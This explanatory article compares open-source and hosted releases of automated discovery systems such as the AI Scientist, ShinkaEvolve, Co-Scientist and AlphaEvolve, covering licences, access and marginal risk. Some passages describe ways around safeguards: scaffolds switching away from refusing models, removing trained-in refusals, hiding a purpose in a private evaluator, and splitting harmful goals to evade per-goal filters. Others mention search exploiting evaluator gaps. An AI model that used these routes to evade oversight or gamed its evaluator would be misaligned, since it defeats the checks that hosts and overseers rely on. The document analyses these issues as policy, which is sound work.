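# Open-source release versus restricted access for automated discovery systems

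## What automated discovery systems are and how they can be released

An automated discovery system is software in which language models generate, test and select hypotheses, programs or research papers with little human input at each step. Developers have applied such systems to machine-learning research, open problems in mathematics, chip design and the search for new uses of existing drugs. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), an overview of AI in science, classifies two of the best-known systems as "scientific AI agents": the AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, and Google's Co-Scientist. Both split a large research goal into stages and assign them to cooperating software agents.

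Developers have released automated discovery systems in very different ways. Sakana AI and its academic partners put their code online for anyone to download. Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, kept their source code private and at first gave access only to selected testers. Access has since widened. In July 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) announced that every Google Cloud customer could use AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. The main difference now is that users can download Sakana AI's code but can use Google's systems only as a service. How much control a developer gives up depends on how its system works and which parts it releases.

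### The discovery loop

The systems share a basic loop in which a language model proposes a candidate, the software runs it, an evaluator scores it, and the software selects candidates to build on. The evaluator can be a program or a model, and its scores determine which candidates the system keeps.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain AlphaEvolve by comparing it with ordinary local search. To find a graph with as many edges as possible and no triangles, a mathematician can start with a random graph, add or remove one edge at a time, and keep the changes that raise the score. AlphaEvolve instead changes a computer program that produces the graph. Each change takes far more computation because it requires a call to a language model, but many good mathematical objects can be described by short programs, and the search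 may need thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, the evolved program is itself a search procedure. It runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best object it finds.

Circle packing is a small example of how these systems work, and Google uses it as the first exercise in its AlphaEvolve tutorial. The task is to place 26 circles inside a square of side one, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A starting program might lay out 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and fit a 26th into one of the gaps, for a total of about 2.541. The system sends this program and its score to a language model and requests an improvement. Suppose the new version enlarges the corner circles and shifts their neighbours to make room. The evaluator runs it, rejects it if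 any circles overlap or extend outside the square, and otherwise adds up the radii. If the total is 2.58, the program joins the pool of examples for later prompts. After enough rounds, the programs are very different from the starting grid program. *EvoAlloc* (2026) prints one that starts from several different layouts, perturbs each for up to 35,000 steps and returns the best packing it has found.

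*ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that the best known total radius for 26 circles was 2.634 before AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586276. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, then reached 2.635983283. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reports that the system needed only 150 candidate programs. AlphaEvolve's evaluator allows no overlap between circles, while ShinkaEvolve's allows an error of one ten-millionth. The difference hardly matters here, because shrinking all 26 radii by that amount removes any overlap and reduces the total by at most 0.0000026, while the two records differ by about 0.00012. Gaps in the evaluator matter more in some other tasks. InfoQ (2026) cautions that an evolutionary search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure, for instance by producing fast code that is subtly wrong in ways the tests do not catch.

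Selection does not have to mean keeping only the winner. One of ShinkaEvolve's methods ranks programs by score and picks the next parent with probability

p_i = r_i^(−α) / Σ_j r_j^(−α),

where r_i is the rank of program i, with 1 for the best. At α = 0 every program has the same chance. As α grows, the search approaches plain hill-climbing from the current leader. Weaker programs stay in the pool because one of them may contain an idea that pays off several rounds later.

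### Four examples

The AI Scientist writes machine-learning papers. It starts from a code template, proposes ideas, searches the literature to see whether they are new, edits and runs the code, plots the results and drafts a manuscript. A language model then reviews the manuscript. Sakana AI built the system with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia, and estimated that the first version cost about $15 per paper to run.

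Agent-design systems search for better AI agents, which are programs that equip a language model with instructions and tools for a task. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) introduced ADAS, an approach in which a "meta agent" writes new agents in code, tests them on validation data and adds them to an archive. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent rewrites its own code without a separate designer, and the new version is scored on a coding benchmark.

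AlphaEvolve is a system that evolves programs, using an automatic score to judge them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how a faster Gemini model generates many ideas, a stronger one generates fewer but better ideas, and a database determines which programs go into the next prompts. The system suits problems whose solutions a computer can check.

Co-Scientist generates and ranks research hypotheses for a scientist who states a goal in ordinary language. Its agents propose, criticise and refine hypotheses, then compare them in simulated debates. The results determine each hypothesis's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses that is also used to rank chess players. Human experts choose what to test. In the leukaemia study in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), oncologists received the thirty top-ranked drug candidates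 and selected five for laboratory testing. Three of the five reduced the viability of cancer cells.

The evaluators in these examples differ greatly in reliability. A circle-packing score is a geometric measurement, while the Elo ratings from simulated debates and the AI Scientist's automated reviews depend on a language model's judgment. Gottweis and colleagues note that their Elo ratings are not based on independent ground truth. Someone who obtains AlphaEvolve still has to write a good evaluator for each new problem, whereas the AI Scientist and Co-Scientist include their own.

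### The parts a developer can release separately

A discovery system's base model is the language model it calls. The scaffold is the code and prompts around the base model that turn it into a discovery system. It assembles requests, runs candidates, stores scores and selects what comes next. A developer can publish the prompts without the rest of the scaffold, and can decide separately whether to publish the evaluator. Each run also produces logs, which record both failed and successful candidates, and results, which are the final programs, papers or hypotheses.

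Actual releases differ in these ways. Gottweis and colleagues withheld Co-Scientist's source code but published its exact prompts and pseudocode (an outline of the program's logic that a computer cannot run). The base model, Gemini, was already publicly available through Google's interfaces. Georgiev and colleagues announced a repository of mathematical problems with code for some of their experiments, so readers could examine constructions without access to the system that found them. Sakana AI released the AI Scientist's code and full experimental results.

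The commercial AlphaEvolve splits the loop between Google and the customer. Google hosts the language models, the program database and the component that writes the prompts, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. The customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, explain that the customer's software fetches candidates from Google, scores them on any machine the customer chooses and sends the scores back. The AlphaEvolve code repository holds the client-side library and examples, according to Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve*. It does not include the search engine, which stays on Google's servers.

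Most of these projects, then, release or withhold a scaffold. The weights of the base model, which are the numbers that training produces, usually belong to someone else. The scaffold still matters. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with the base models frozen, changes to the agent's code alone raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, from 20.0% to 50.0%. But a scaffold cannot work without a model. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, and ShinkaEvolve supports GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. A user who runs either scaffold on a commercial model needs an account with the company that serves the model. That company receives the prompts and, unlike the scaffold's developer, can refuse a request or close the account.

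Users may be able to get around this safeguard by switching models, and some scaffolds switch automatically. ShinkaEvolve sends a larger share of requests to whichever model has recently produced the largest improvements over the parent program. A model that refused a task would produce no improvements, so the search would probably shift toward models that accept it. Users can also avoid the model companies by running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own hardware. Sakana AI tried the AI Scientist with DeepSeek and Llama-3 and listed "guaranteed availability" among the advantages of open models, although Claude Sonnet wrote the best papers at the time. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports a strong balance of quality and cost from an open scaffold running on open-weight models. The only refusals left in such a setup are those trained into the weights, and users can try to remove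 them with further training.

A weaker model is good enough for some problems but not others. Georgiev and colleagues found that the cheapest way to beat the published bound on one fairly simple inequality was to run their cheapest model many times, which cost a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the same model never found the most elaborate constructions. A company that withdraws its best model from a user would therefore stop some projects but barely slow others.

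### The range of release options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a generative model, from least to most open: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases make outside research and auditing easier but misuse harder to control. The practical options for discovery systems are somewhat different, and the table shows what control each leaves with the developer.

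| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer can still monitor | What the developer can still revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | A description of the method | Nothing | Nothing |
| Pseudocode and prompts | The scaffold's logic and wording, with no running code | Nothing | Nothing |
| Results with verification code | Finished outputs and a way to check them | Nothing | Nothing |
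| Selected testers | Use of the working system by invitation | Who the testers are and what they send to the server | Any tester's access |
| Paid hosted service | Use of the working system for any accepted customer | Accounts and traffic, but not work on the customer's machines | Accounts, features or the whole service |
| Restricted-licence code | A running scaffold with conditions on its use | Nothing directly; a breach has to come to light some other way | Legal permission, but not the copies |
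| Open-source code | A running scaffold with no limits on use or field | Nothing | Nothing already released, only future updates |

The developer's control does not fall steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. A paper gives readers the least to work with, but its authors cannot take it back, and a competent team can use it to write a reimplementation, which is an independent rebuild from the published description. A hosted service gives users far more practical capability, but the developer can switch it off within hours. One system can also occupy several rows. Co-Scientist has public pseudocode and prompts, a private codebase, and a hosted version that Google is opening to researchers who register.

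Hosted access means that users run the system on the developer's servers and never receive the source code. It becomes structured access when the developer also controls who uses the system, for what purpose, and how that use is logged. AlphaEvolve's private preview, which began in December 2025, was a form of structured access. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) told interested customers to approach their Google Cloud representative with a suitable problem. Solaiman notes that testers can let others in by sharing a login or a screen, but still considers such controls a real barrier.

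How much of a user's work the host can see varies widely between services. Co-Scientist receives the research goal in plain language, so Google can screen it, and Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes custom classifiers that flag unethical goals. AlphaEvolve receives a problem description, a starting program and a stream of scores, which the service stores in its database with "descriptive structural insights" about each program, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. Google need not see the evaluator, the data behind it or the machine on which the finished program will run, so a customer could describe the problem in neutral terms and keep its purpose in the evaluator. Google Cloud's documentation also states that AlphaEvolve does not support Model Armor, the company's product for screening prompts and responses, and it is unclear what other checks Google applies.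 Closing an account stops the service from producing new candidates for the customer, who still keeps every program already returned.

Once people can download code, the licence, rather than the developer's server, sets the limits on its use. Publishing source code for anyone to download is an open release under any licence, but the code is open source only if the licence does not restrict how or in what field people use it. ShinkaEvolve's Apache 2.0 licence meets that test. A restricted licence may forbid certain uses or require users to disclose what they did. It gives the developer grounds for a legal claim against users who break its terms, but it does not technically prevent them from doing so. Solaiman observes that large models are too big for many people to run, even when they can download them. Scaffolds, by contrast, are ordinary software small enough to run on a laptop, and the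 main expenses are the model calls and the computing the evaluator needs.

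## What was released, to whom and on what terms

Sakana AI and its university collaborators have published the code of five discovery systems since August 2024, usually with the first paper or soon after it. Google described Co-Scientist in February 2025 and AlphaEvolve in May 2025, and took more than a year to open either one beyond selected users. The table lists the seven systems by the date they became public, and its last column describes the options open to someone with no connection to the developer.

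| System and first public date | What the developer made available | Terms and later changes | What a stranger can do today |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, version 1 (August 2024) | Code, prompts, three templates and the full experimental runs | Apache 2.0 at first; a non-standard licence by May 2026 | Download, run and modify it |
| ADAS (August 2024) | Code | Licence in the repository | Download, run and modify it |
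| Co-Scientist (February 2025) | Prompts and pseudocode for all; the working system for selected testers | Rollout to individual researchers announced on 19 May 2026 | Read the method and register for the hosted version |
| AI Scientist, version 2 (April 2025) | Code and generated papers | Probably a custom licence that requires disclosure of AI authorship | Download, run and modify it |
| AlphaEvolve (May 2025) | A paper on the method | Private preview from 9 December 2025; on sale since 9 July 2026 | Buy it as a service and download the client library, but not the search engine |
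| Darwin Gödel Machine (May 2025) | Code | Licence in the repository | Download, run and modify it |
| ShinkaEvolve (September 2025) | Code | Apache 2.0 | Download, run and modify it, and build it into a commercial product |

### What the AI Scientist download contains

The AI Scientist's repository dates from 12 August 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *The AI Scientist*, an entry in an index of open-source projects. Sakana AI published its full results with the code, so readers can look beyond the best papers. GitHub's *The AI Scientist*, another user's copy of the repository from around the end of 2024, links to every run behind the first paper. Each combination of base model and template has about 50 ideas.

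A template is a small working experiment that the system can alter. The repository came with three templates. One trains a small language model, another improves diffusion models (which turn random noise into samples) on simple data, and the third studies "grokking", in which a network suddenly begins to generalise after a long period of training. To use the system in a new field, a user writes a new template, which consists of a baseline experiment script, a plotting script, a task description, a few seed ideas and a layout file for the paper. Outsiders soon wrote their own, and the copy on GitHub lists six community templates, including ones for infectious disease modelling, quantum chemistry and earthquake prediction. The developers linked to these templates but did not maintain them.

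The experiments train neural networks, and the instructions specify Linux and an NVIDIA graphics processor. The 2024 copy supports base models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Meta, and users can add others by editing one file. It can reach Anthropic's Claude through Anthropic, Amazon or Google, so a user who lost one account might still get the same model elsewhere. The instructions recommend a DeepSeek model as a much cheaper alternative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They warn users to isolate the software because it runs code written by a language model.

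The download includes the Automated Reviewer, the component that grades finished papers, and anyone can use it on a paper by a human author. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares the reviewer's verdicts with real acceptance decisions at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The reviewer's balanced accuracy, which averages its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 69% on papers from before its base model's training cutoff and 66% on papers from the following year. Human reviewers scored 66% in a 2021 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, where two committees judged the same submissions.

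Sakana AI describes this as matching human performance, but the Automated Reviewer makes different mistakes from human reviewers. It accepted 45% of the older papers that ICLR had rejected and 52% of the newer ones, while the corresponding figure for human reviewers at NeurIPS was 17%. Yamada and colleagues caution that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences had different pools of papers. Still, the gap is large enough that an editor who used the downloaded reviewer as a filter should expect it to be lenient.

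### Version 2 and the Nature paper

The second version of the AI Scientist works without a template. A user describes a research topic in a text file. The software drafts ideas, then goes through four stages: a preliminary test, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributed. In each stage, the software tries several branches in parallel, repairs some that crash, and carries the most promising one forward. Yamada and colleagues report that a complete run takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

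hoangyell's *AI Scientist-v2*, a software developer's walkthrough, puts the main run at $15 to $20, plus about $5 for writing the paper. The second version fails more often than the first, which remains the better choice for a well-defined task with a good template. Its advantage is range. It can fetch datasets from Hugging Face, a public repository, and users can add their own by storing the files locally and describing them in the prompt.

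Before the second version's code was public, the team submitted three papers it had generated to a workshop at ICLR 2025. One received an average score of 6.33, which Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* places above the average acceptance threshold. The conference leadership and workshop organisers had given permission, an ethics board at the University of British Columbia had approved the study, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system. The team withdrew the successful paper after review, as it had decided in advance. Once the code was released in April 2025, anyone could produce similar papers without such arrangements, and any condition Sakana AI wanted to place on them had to be in the licence.

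*Nature* published a combined account of both versions in March 2026, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the article with attribution. The paper gives the prompts, settings and datasets needed to repeat much of the work. Users must still get the base models from other companies. Yamada and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 for ideas, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for code, GPT-4o for checking figures and o4-mini for reviews.

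Newer models may make the same download more capable. Yamada and colleagues ran the AI Scientist with a range of base models and found that paper quality rose with the model's release date and with the number of experiments allowed per paper. The Automated Reviewer supplied the scores, so its leniency may have raised them, and a human panel might have seen a smaller improvement. The trend still matters because nobody can recall the release. A person who copied the scaffold in 2025 can connect it to a better model in 2026 without any further decision by Sakana AI.

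### Which licence covers the AI Scientist

Published accounts disagree about the AI Scientist's licence, partly because the licence appears to have changed. Sakana AI released the first version under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows any use, including commercial use, as long as anyone who passes the code on keeps the required notices. Ecosyste.ms recorded that licence on 3 December 2024, when the repository had 8,281 stars (users' bookmarks on GitHub). A list reproduced on the same page still gives Apache 2.0 beside a higher count of 8,758 stars, so the licence probably changed some time after that date.

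By 18 May 2026 the first version had a different licence. *Sakana AI Scientist (v1)* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of research systems, lists the licence as "Other" and not approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source. According to hoangyell, the second version has a custom "AI Scientist Source Code License" that requires anyone who publishes the system's output to disclose AI authorship. Skila AI's software directory page, *SakanaAI/AI-Scientist-v2*, also lists the licence as "other" and mentions that the repository provides wording for the disclosure. The first version may now have the same licence, but the catalogue entry does not name it.

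Yamada and colleagues nevertheless state that both repositories are under Apache 2.0. Papers in *Nature* often take many months to go from submission to print, so the statement may describe an earlier state of the repositories. A personal blog and a software directory are weak sources on a legal question, but they agree with each other, and the catalogue entry supports them on the first version. Someone who downloads either version now should therefore expect a non-standard licence, and should rely on the licence file in the download rather than on the paper.

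The terms a laboratory must follow can depend on when it copied the code. Suppose one laboratory copied the first version under Apache 2.0 in November 2024 and another downloads the second version today. Permission under Apache 2.0 is irrevocable for users who keep to its terms, so the first laboratory can keep using its copy, sell a product built on it and publish generated papers. The licence does not require it to mention AI. The second laboratory has to disclose AI authorship if the custom licence applies. If the first laboratory later adds new code from Sakana AI, the newer terms apply to that code. A conference can require disclosure from both laboratories, whatever their licences allow.

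Many people hold copies under the older terms. By 3 December 2024, less than four months after the repository appeared, GitHub users had made 1,167 forks, which are copies under their own accounts. That figure excludes people who only downloaded the files.

Sakana AI still referred to its "open-source releases" when it announced the *Nature* paper, though the term, strictly defined, fits the 2024 copies better than the current ones. The company watermarks the papers it generates and recommends that others do the same. For other users' papers, the disclosure clause is the nearest equivalent to a watermark.

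### The other open releases

The ADAS paper (August 2024) and the Darwin Gödel Machine paper (May 2025) also came with public code. ShinkaEvolve followed in September 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets a company change the search method, combine it with private software and sell the result without publishing its changes.

The five open releases share many authors. The ADAS paper shares all three of its authors (Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune) with the *Nature* paper, and the Darwin Gödel Machine paper shares four of its five with the *Nature* paper. Robert Lange, who co-led the AI Scientist, is first author on the ShinkaEvolve paper. Yamada and colleagues disclose that Clune is also affiliated with Google DeepMind, which is on the restricted-access side of this comparison.

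This overlap limits what the release record can prove. The seven systems come from one network of researchers and one large company, so their releases may not reflect seven separate decisions about openness. A general preference for publishing code among the researchers, and for selling services at the company, could explain most of the pattern without any judgment about a particular system's risks.

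### Co-Scientist's move from testers to individuals

Google first offered Co-Scientist to outside research organisations through a Trusted Tester Program, which it announced in February 2025. It has also offered previews to enterprise customers. On 19 May 2026, Google announced a rollout to individual researchers.

Researchers who register no longer need to belong to a selected organisation, though Google still controls admission. The source code remains private for all users, including the original testers.

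### AlphaEvolve's move from preview to sale

Google was AlphaEvolve's first user. When Google DeepMind introduced the system in May 2025, it presented both results on open mathematics problems and algorithms it had developed for Google's own infrastructure. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria describe one that schedules tasks in the company's data centres and recovers on average 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. Another sped up an important component of Gemini by 23%, which cut the model's training time by 1%. Some mathematicians outside the company also used AlphaEvolve through joint research, such as Georgiev and colleagues' work on several dozen open problems.

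The private preview of 9 December 2025 was for Google Cloud customers with a problem they could define in code and measure objectively. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius present accounts from sixteen organisations that had used AlphaEvolve by the following July. Fourteen were companies, in fields from chip design and drug discovery to warehousing and advertising, and the other two were Old Dominion University in Virginia and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. One of the companies was Kuro Games, a Chinese games studio, so Google did not limit early access to American and European firms.

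The size of these users' searches varied widely. The payments company Klarna tried nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks while speeding up the training of one of its models. The retailer Coolblue improved a sales forecast by more than 5% in about 200 iterations, and the university laboratory ran about 500 evaluations in a search for programs that model ageing and death rates. Google selected these accounts for a product announcement, so they are better evidence of who had working access than of the results a typical customer should expect.

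On 9 July 2026, seven months after the preview began, Google stopped requiring an invitation to use AlphaEvolve. Beyer announced that customers can reach it through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the company's service for running AI agents. Customers mark which parts of the starting program AlphaEvolve may change, and their evaluator must be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same program the same score. Google provides introductory and more advanced examples and a guide to good practice.

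InfoQ reported that Google also published an AlphaEvolve Skill, a package that lets coding agents run the optimisation workflow. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius name Claude Code as one of the tools that can use it, so customers can control AlphaEvolve with software from Anthropic, one of Google's main competitors.

Paying customers still have less freedom than people who download an open system. ShinkaEvolve users can rewrite the code that selects the next parent program, but AlphaEvolve customers cannot change that part of their system. Google did give up some control with the July change, because ordinary customers no longer have to persuade a representative that a problem is suitable before starting work.

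### Access for US national laboratories

Oak Ridge received AlphaEvolve under a separate arrangement. The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and has a partnership with Google DeepMind that provides early access to Google DeepMind's AI tools for science.

Oak Ridge used AlphaEvolve with Frontier, the first exascale supercomputer, meaning one that can perform at least a billion billion calculations per second. The lab wanted to find faster kernels, the small programs that do heavy calculations on graphics processors. These kernels mixed numbers of different precision. Lower precision saves time and memory but can introduce errors, so a faster kernel was useful only if its answers stayed accurate enough.

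Language models in the cloud wrote the candidate programs. Frontier compiled them, ran them on its own AMD processors and checked their speed and numerical accuracy, and the results guided the next round. Paying customers now divide the work with the cloud service in much the same way. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius say the laboratory had early access to the tool and mention no transfer of source code.

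## The reasons given for opening or withholding the systems

Google has given explicit reasons for keeping Co-Scientist's code private, while Sakana AI announced the release of the AI Scientist's code in a single sentence. Both explanations may be incomplete, since commercial interests and researchers' habits may also have influenced the decisions. Readers can still test a stated reason by asking what it would justify withholding or releasing, and whether the developer's other decisions are consistent with it.

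### Why Google withheld Co-Scientist's code

In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis and colleagues give three reasons for not releasing the code: the system depends on Google's proprietary infrastructure, it needs substantial computing resources, and unmonitored autonomous use would have safety implications. The paper includes pseudocode and the exact prompts, and describes the framework as model-agnostic, meaning it can work with different base models. The original preprint, *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), also calls the system model-agnostic and reports that it needed no special training of the base model.

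The infrastructure reason is plausible for part of the code. Co-Scientist runs many agents at once through a task system that allocates computing capacity, and the agents call web search and specialised models. Software built inside a large company often relies on internal services that outsiders cannot reach, and engineers need time to remove those links. This makes a release inconvenient but not impossible. Google could publish the agents' logic and leave gaps where the internal services were, and the prompts and pseudocode already come close to this. The largest proprietary component is Gemini, which outsiders can reach through Google's public interfaces or replace with another model, because the design is model-agnostic.

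The computing reason is weaker. Gottweis and colleagues tested Co-Scientist on 15 research goals chosen by experts and found that its hypotheses improved as it spent more computation on each goal. In a separate test, it took two days to reach a hypothesis about how certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species. A user with a small budget might therefore get poor results from a downloaded copy. This is a good reason to offer a hosted version to people who cannot run their own, but not to withhold the code from a university or company that can pay for the computing. It also weakens the safety reason, because the more computing Co-Scientist needs, the fewer people could run it without supervision.

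Safety is the strongest of the three reasons, because several of Co-Scientist's safeguards work only while Google runs the software. The preprint lists eight safeguards, and the table shows what would probably happen to six of them if Google published the code.

| Safeguard in the hosted system | After a download, with Gemini as the base model | After a download, with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
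| Safety training in the public Gemini models | Still works | Depends on the new model, and users can try to undo its training |
| Automated review that rejects unsafe research goals | The user can delete it | The user can delete it |
| Review that removes unsafe hypotheses from the tournament | The user can delete it | The user can delete it |
| An agent that watches the overall direction of the research | Warns only the user, who can switch it off | Warns only the user, who can switch it off |
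| Logs of all activity | Google receives the calls to Gemini but not the rest of the run | Google receives nothing |
| Admission through the tester programme | Ends | Ends |

Logging is the clearest advantage of hosting. If a user splits a harmful project into five harmless-looking questions and asks them over a month, a filter that judges one goal at a time would probably accept all five. A host that keeps the full history can notice the pattern, close the account and identify the customer. It can also repair a weakness in the filter for every user at once, whereas the developer of a downloaded system can only publish an update and hope that people install it. Someone with the code could also try thousands of rewordings against the goal review on a private machine, without the record that each attempt leaves on Google's servers.

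These advantages depend on someone reading and understanding the logs. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that language models used as safety judges may disagree with human experts in specialised fields, and they call for human involvement. Their preprint reports a preliminary test of the goal review on 1,200 adversarial goals, but a host also needs to know what users do with the answers, and Google cannot observe a customer's laboratory.

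The published prompts and pseudocode limit how much protection Google gets from keeping the code private. Co-Scientist's designers intended scientists to direct the work and make the final decisions, but a team could use the published description to build a similar system without human oversight, connect it to another model and leave out the safety reviews. Withholding the code mainly stops people who lack the skill or patience to do this, and language models that write software have lowered the skill required. The safety reason would have been more convincing if Google had also withheld the prompts, although outside scientists would then have known much less about how Co-Scientist produced its results.

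The Trusted Tester Program had more than one purpose. The preprint lists it as a safeguard, but describes its task as gathering "real-world feedback on the utility and robustness of the system" and also presents it as a way to reach many more researchers. Software companies run this kind of trial for ordinary products, and a trial can improve safety as well as quality. Google may have extended access to individual researchers in May 2026 because it judged its safeguards ready for a wider group, or because it judged the product ready. Figures on how many applicants and research goals Google rejected during the trial, and why, would help to distinguish these explanations.

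### The commercial case for AlphaEvolve

In its announcements, Google makes a commercial case for AlphaEvolve based on the savings it has brought the company and its customers. A company that sells program search as a service has a reason to keep its system private, since a rival cloud provider could otherwise run the same system and charge less.

Co-Scientist's three reasons would apply unevenly to AlphaEvolve. The infrastructure reason may hold, because Google developed AlphaEvolve partly to improve its own data centres and chips. The computing reason would be weak for small problems, as some of the searches by Georgiev and colleagues cost only a few dollars. The safety reason would be hard to reconcile with the general sale in July 2026, because a company that was very worried about unknown users would probably not drop the invitation requirement when it couldn't see each customer's evaluator.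 Google might still believe that paid accounts, and the power to close them, give it enough control.

### The case for publishing the code

In its launch post for the AI Scientist, Sakana AI gives no reason for releasing the code. It hopes the system will "democratize research and significantly accelerate scientific progress", but connects this hope to the low cost of each paper. It also praises open models for their transparency and flexibility, but it is referring to the base models the scaffold calls, so this explains a preference for DeepSeek or Llama-3 more than the decision to publish the scaffold.

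In the same post, Sakana AI warns that automated papers could overload reviewers. It also describes a possible accident in which the system gains access to a "cloud lab", where robots carry out biology experiments, and creates a dangerous virus or poison before anyone notices. It then calls on machine-learning researchers to make aligning such systems an immediate priority. Although Sakana AI does not make the argument itself, this appeal gives some support to an open release, because researchers can study a system's failures much more easily when they can run and alter it.

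The developers give their main advice on safe use in the first AI Scientist paper, which recommends running the software in a container (a type of sandbox), limiting its storage, and blocking internet access except to the literature database Semantic Scholar. A host could impose these limits on every run. Users who download the software can ignore them, and those most likely to do so include the careless and the malicious.

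Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune defended publication more explicitly in the ADAS paper. They argued that anyone with paid access to a strong language model could easily write a program that searches for better agents, without expensive hardware. They concluded that other researchers were better off knowing how powerful these methods were, and that some might then develop safer versions. Clune and Lu also helped develop the AI Scientist, so the argument may reflect how that team thought about its own release.

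The ADAS argument is reasonable, but it applies to benefits as well as risks. If a competent programmer can write the system in a few days, publishing the code gives little help to a determined attacker or a determined safety researcher. The release matters most to people who would use the system if it were free and ready to run but would not build it themselves. Whether publication does more good than harm depends on what these people want to do with it. Most are probably students and researchers with harmless projects, although conference organisers might worry about those who want to add to their publication lists quickly.

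Reproducibility is another common reason for publishing research code, but how far it supports an open release depends on which claim readers want to check. To confirm that AlphaEvolve found a better circle packing, they need only the finished packing and a short program that measures it. To confirm that a drug proposed by Co-Scientist slows the growth of leukaemia cells, they need the drug and a laboratory. Neither check requires the scaffold. But to check a claim that a system reached its result without human help, readers need to know how the system ran, how many attempts it made and who chose among them.

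Reproducing a system's run takes more than its code. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working research systems and found that developers had released code for 20 of them (83%), but the necessary random seeds or execution records for only nine (38%). The sample is small and centres on computing research. Two people classified the systems separately and agreed more often about which files a developer had released than about how autonomous a system was, so these two percentages are among the survey's more dependable results.

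Sakana AI did better than most in this respect because it published its full experimental runs with the code. Developers who cite reproducibility but publish only a scaffold have only partly provided it. A company that kept its scaffold private but released complete logs would let outsiders check some claims that they cannot check from code. Ding and colleagues cite the "Robot Scientist" systems, which automated yeast experiments in the 2000s, as a precedent. Those systems recorded their hypotheses and the origin of each result in a form that other software could read.

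Both sides claim wide access as a goal. Gottweis and colleagues also write of AI's potential to "democratize access to scientific information", especially in neglected and poorly funded fields. A biologist with no programming experience will find it easier to type a question into a hosted Co-Scientist than to install the AI Scientist on a Linux machine with an NVIDIA processor. A programmer whom Google turns away, or who wants to change how the system selects ideas, needs code they can download. Widening access is therefore a reason both to host a system and to release its code, and a developer could do both.

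### Marginal risk

Sakana AI's warnings describe what an automated discovery system might do, but a release decision depends on how much harm the release adds. This addition is the marginal risk:

marginal risk = H(release) − H(no release),

where H is the expected harm over some period, after people have taken whatever defensive steps they can. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that studies of open-weight models should measure this difference. A study that shows only that people can misuse an open model leaves out what they could already do with a search engine or a closed model.

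Two invented examples show how much marginal risk can vary. In the first, 1,000 people use open tools to submit 20 machine-written papers each per year, or 20,000 in total. A developer then publishes another paper-writing scaffold that is slightly easier to install, and 20 more people start submitting papers at the same rate. The total rises to 20,400, so the marginal risk is 400 unwanted papers. Withholding the new scaffold would prevent only about 2% of the total, and conference organisers would still have a serious problem.

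In the second example, five groups can each find four exploitable flaws a year in widely used software, or 20 in total. A developer then publishes a scaffold with a ready-made evaluator for finding such flaws, and no comparable tool exists. Now 200 groups find four flaws each, or 800 a year. Defenders use the same scaffold to repair 300 of them before anyone exploits them, which leaves 500. The marginal risk is therefore 480 exploitable flaws a year. If the defenders had repaired 790, ten would remain, which is ten fewer than before the release.

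The AI Scientist does not fit either example well. In August 2024, Sakana AI called it "the first comprehensive system for fully automatic scientific discovery". If that was accurate, the developers could not also argue that the release added little because equivalents were already available. They could still have argued that the papers it produced were too weak to do much damage, or that others would soon build something similar. By 2026, most of the systems in Ding and colleagues' survey were available as code, so releasing another paper-writing scaffold of similar quality would probably add much less.

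Assessing each release by its marginal risk can miss the combined harm of many releases. Suppose ten developers each publish a scaffold that increases some kind of harm by 2%. Each can truthfully describe the marginal risk as small, but together they increase the harm by about 22%. Earlier releases also become part of the baseline for later ones, so later developers can cite them as a reason not to worry. Marginal risk is still the right measure for a single decision, but funders, publishers and governments who set rules for many projects also need to consider the total.

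A developer's estimate of harm also depends on the period it covers, because later base models can make the same scaffold more capable. An estimate limited to the models available in August 2024 would have left out improvements that Sakana AI itself predicted.

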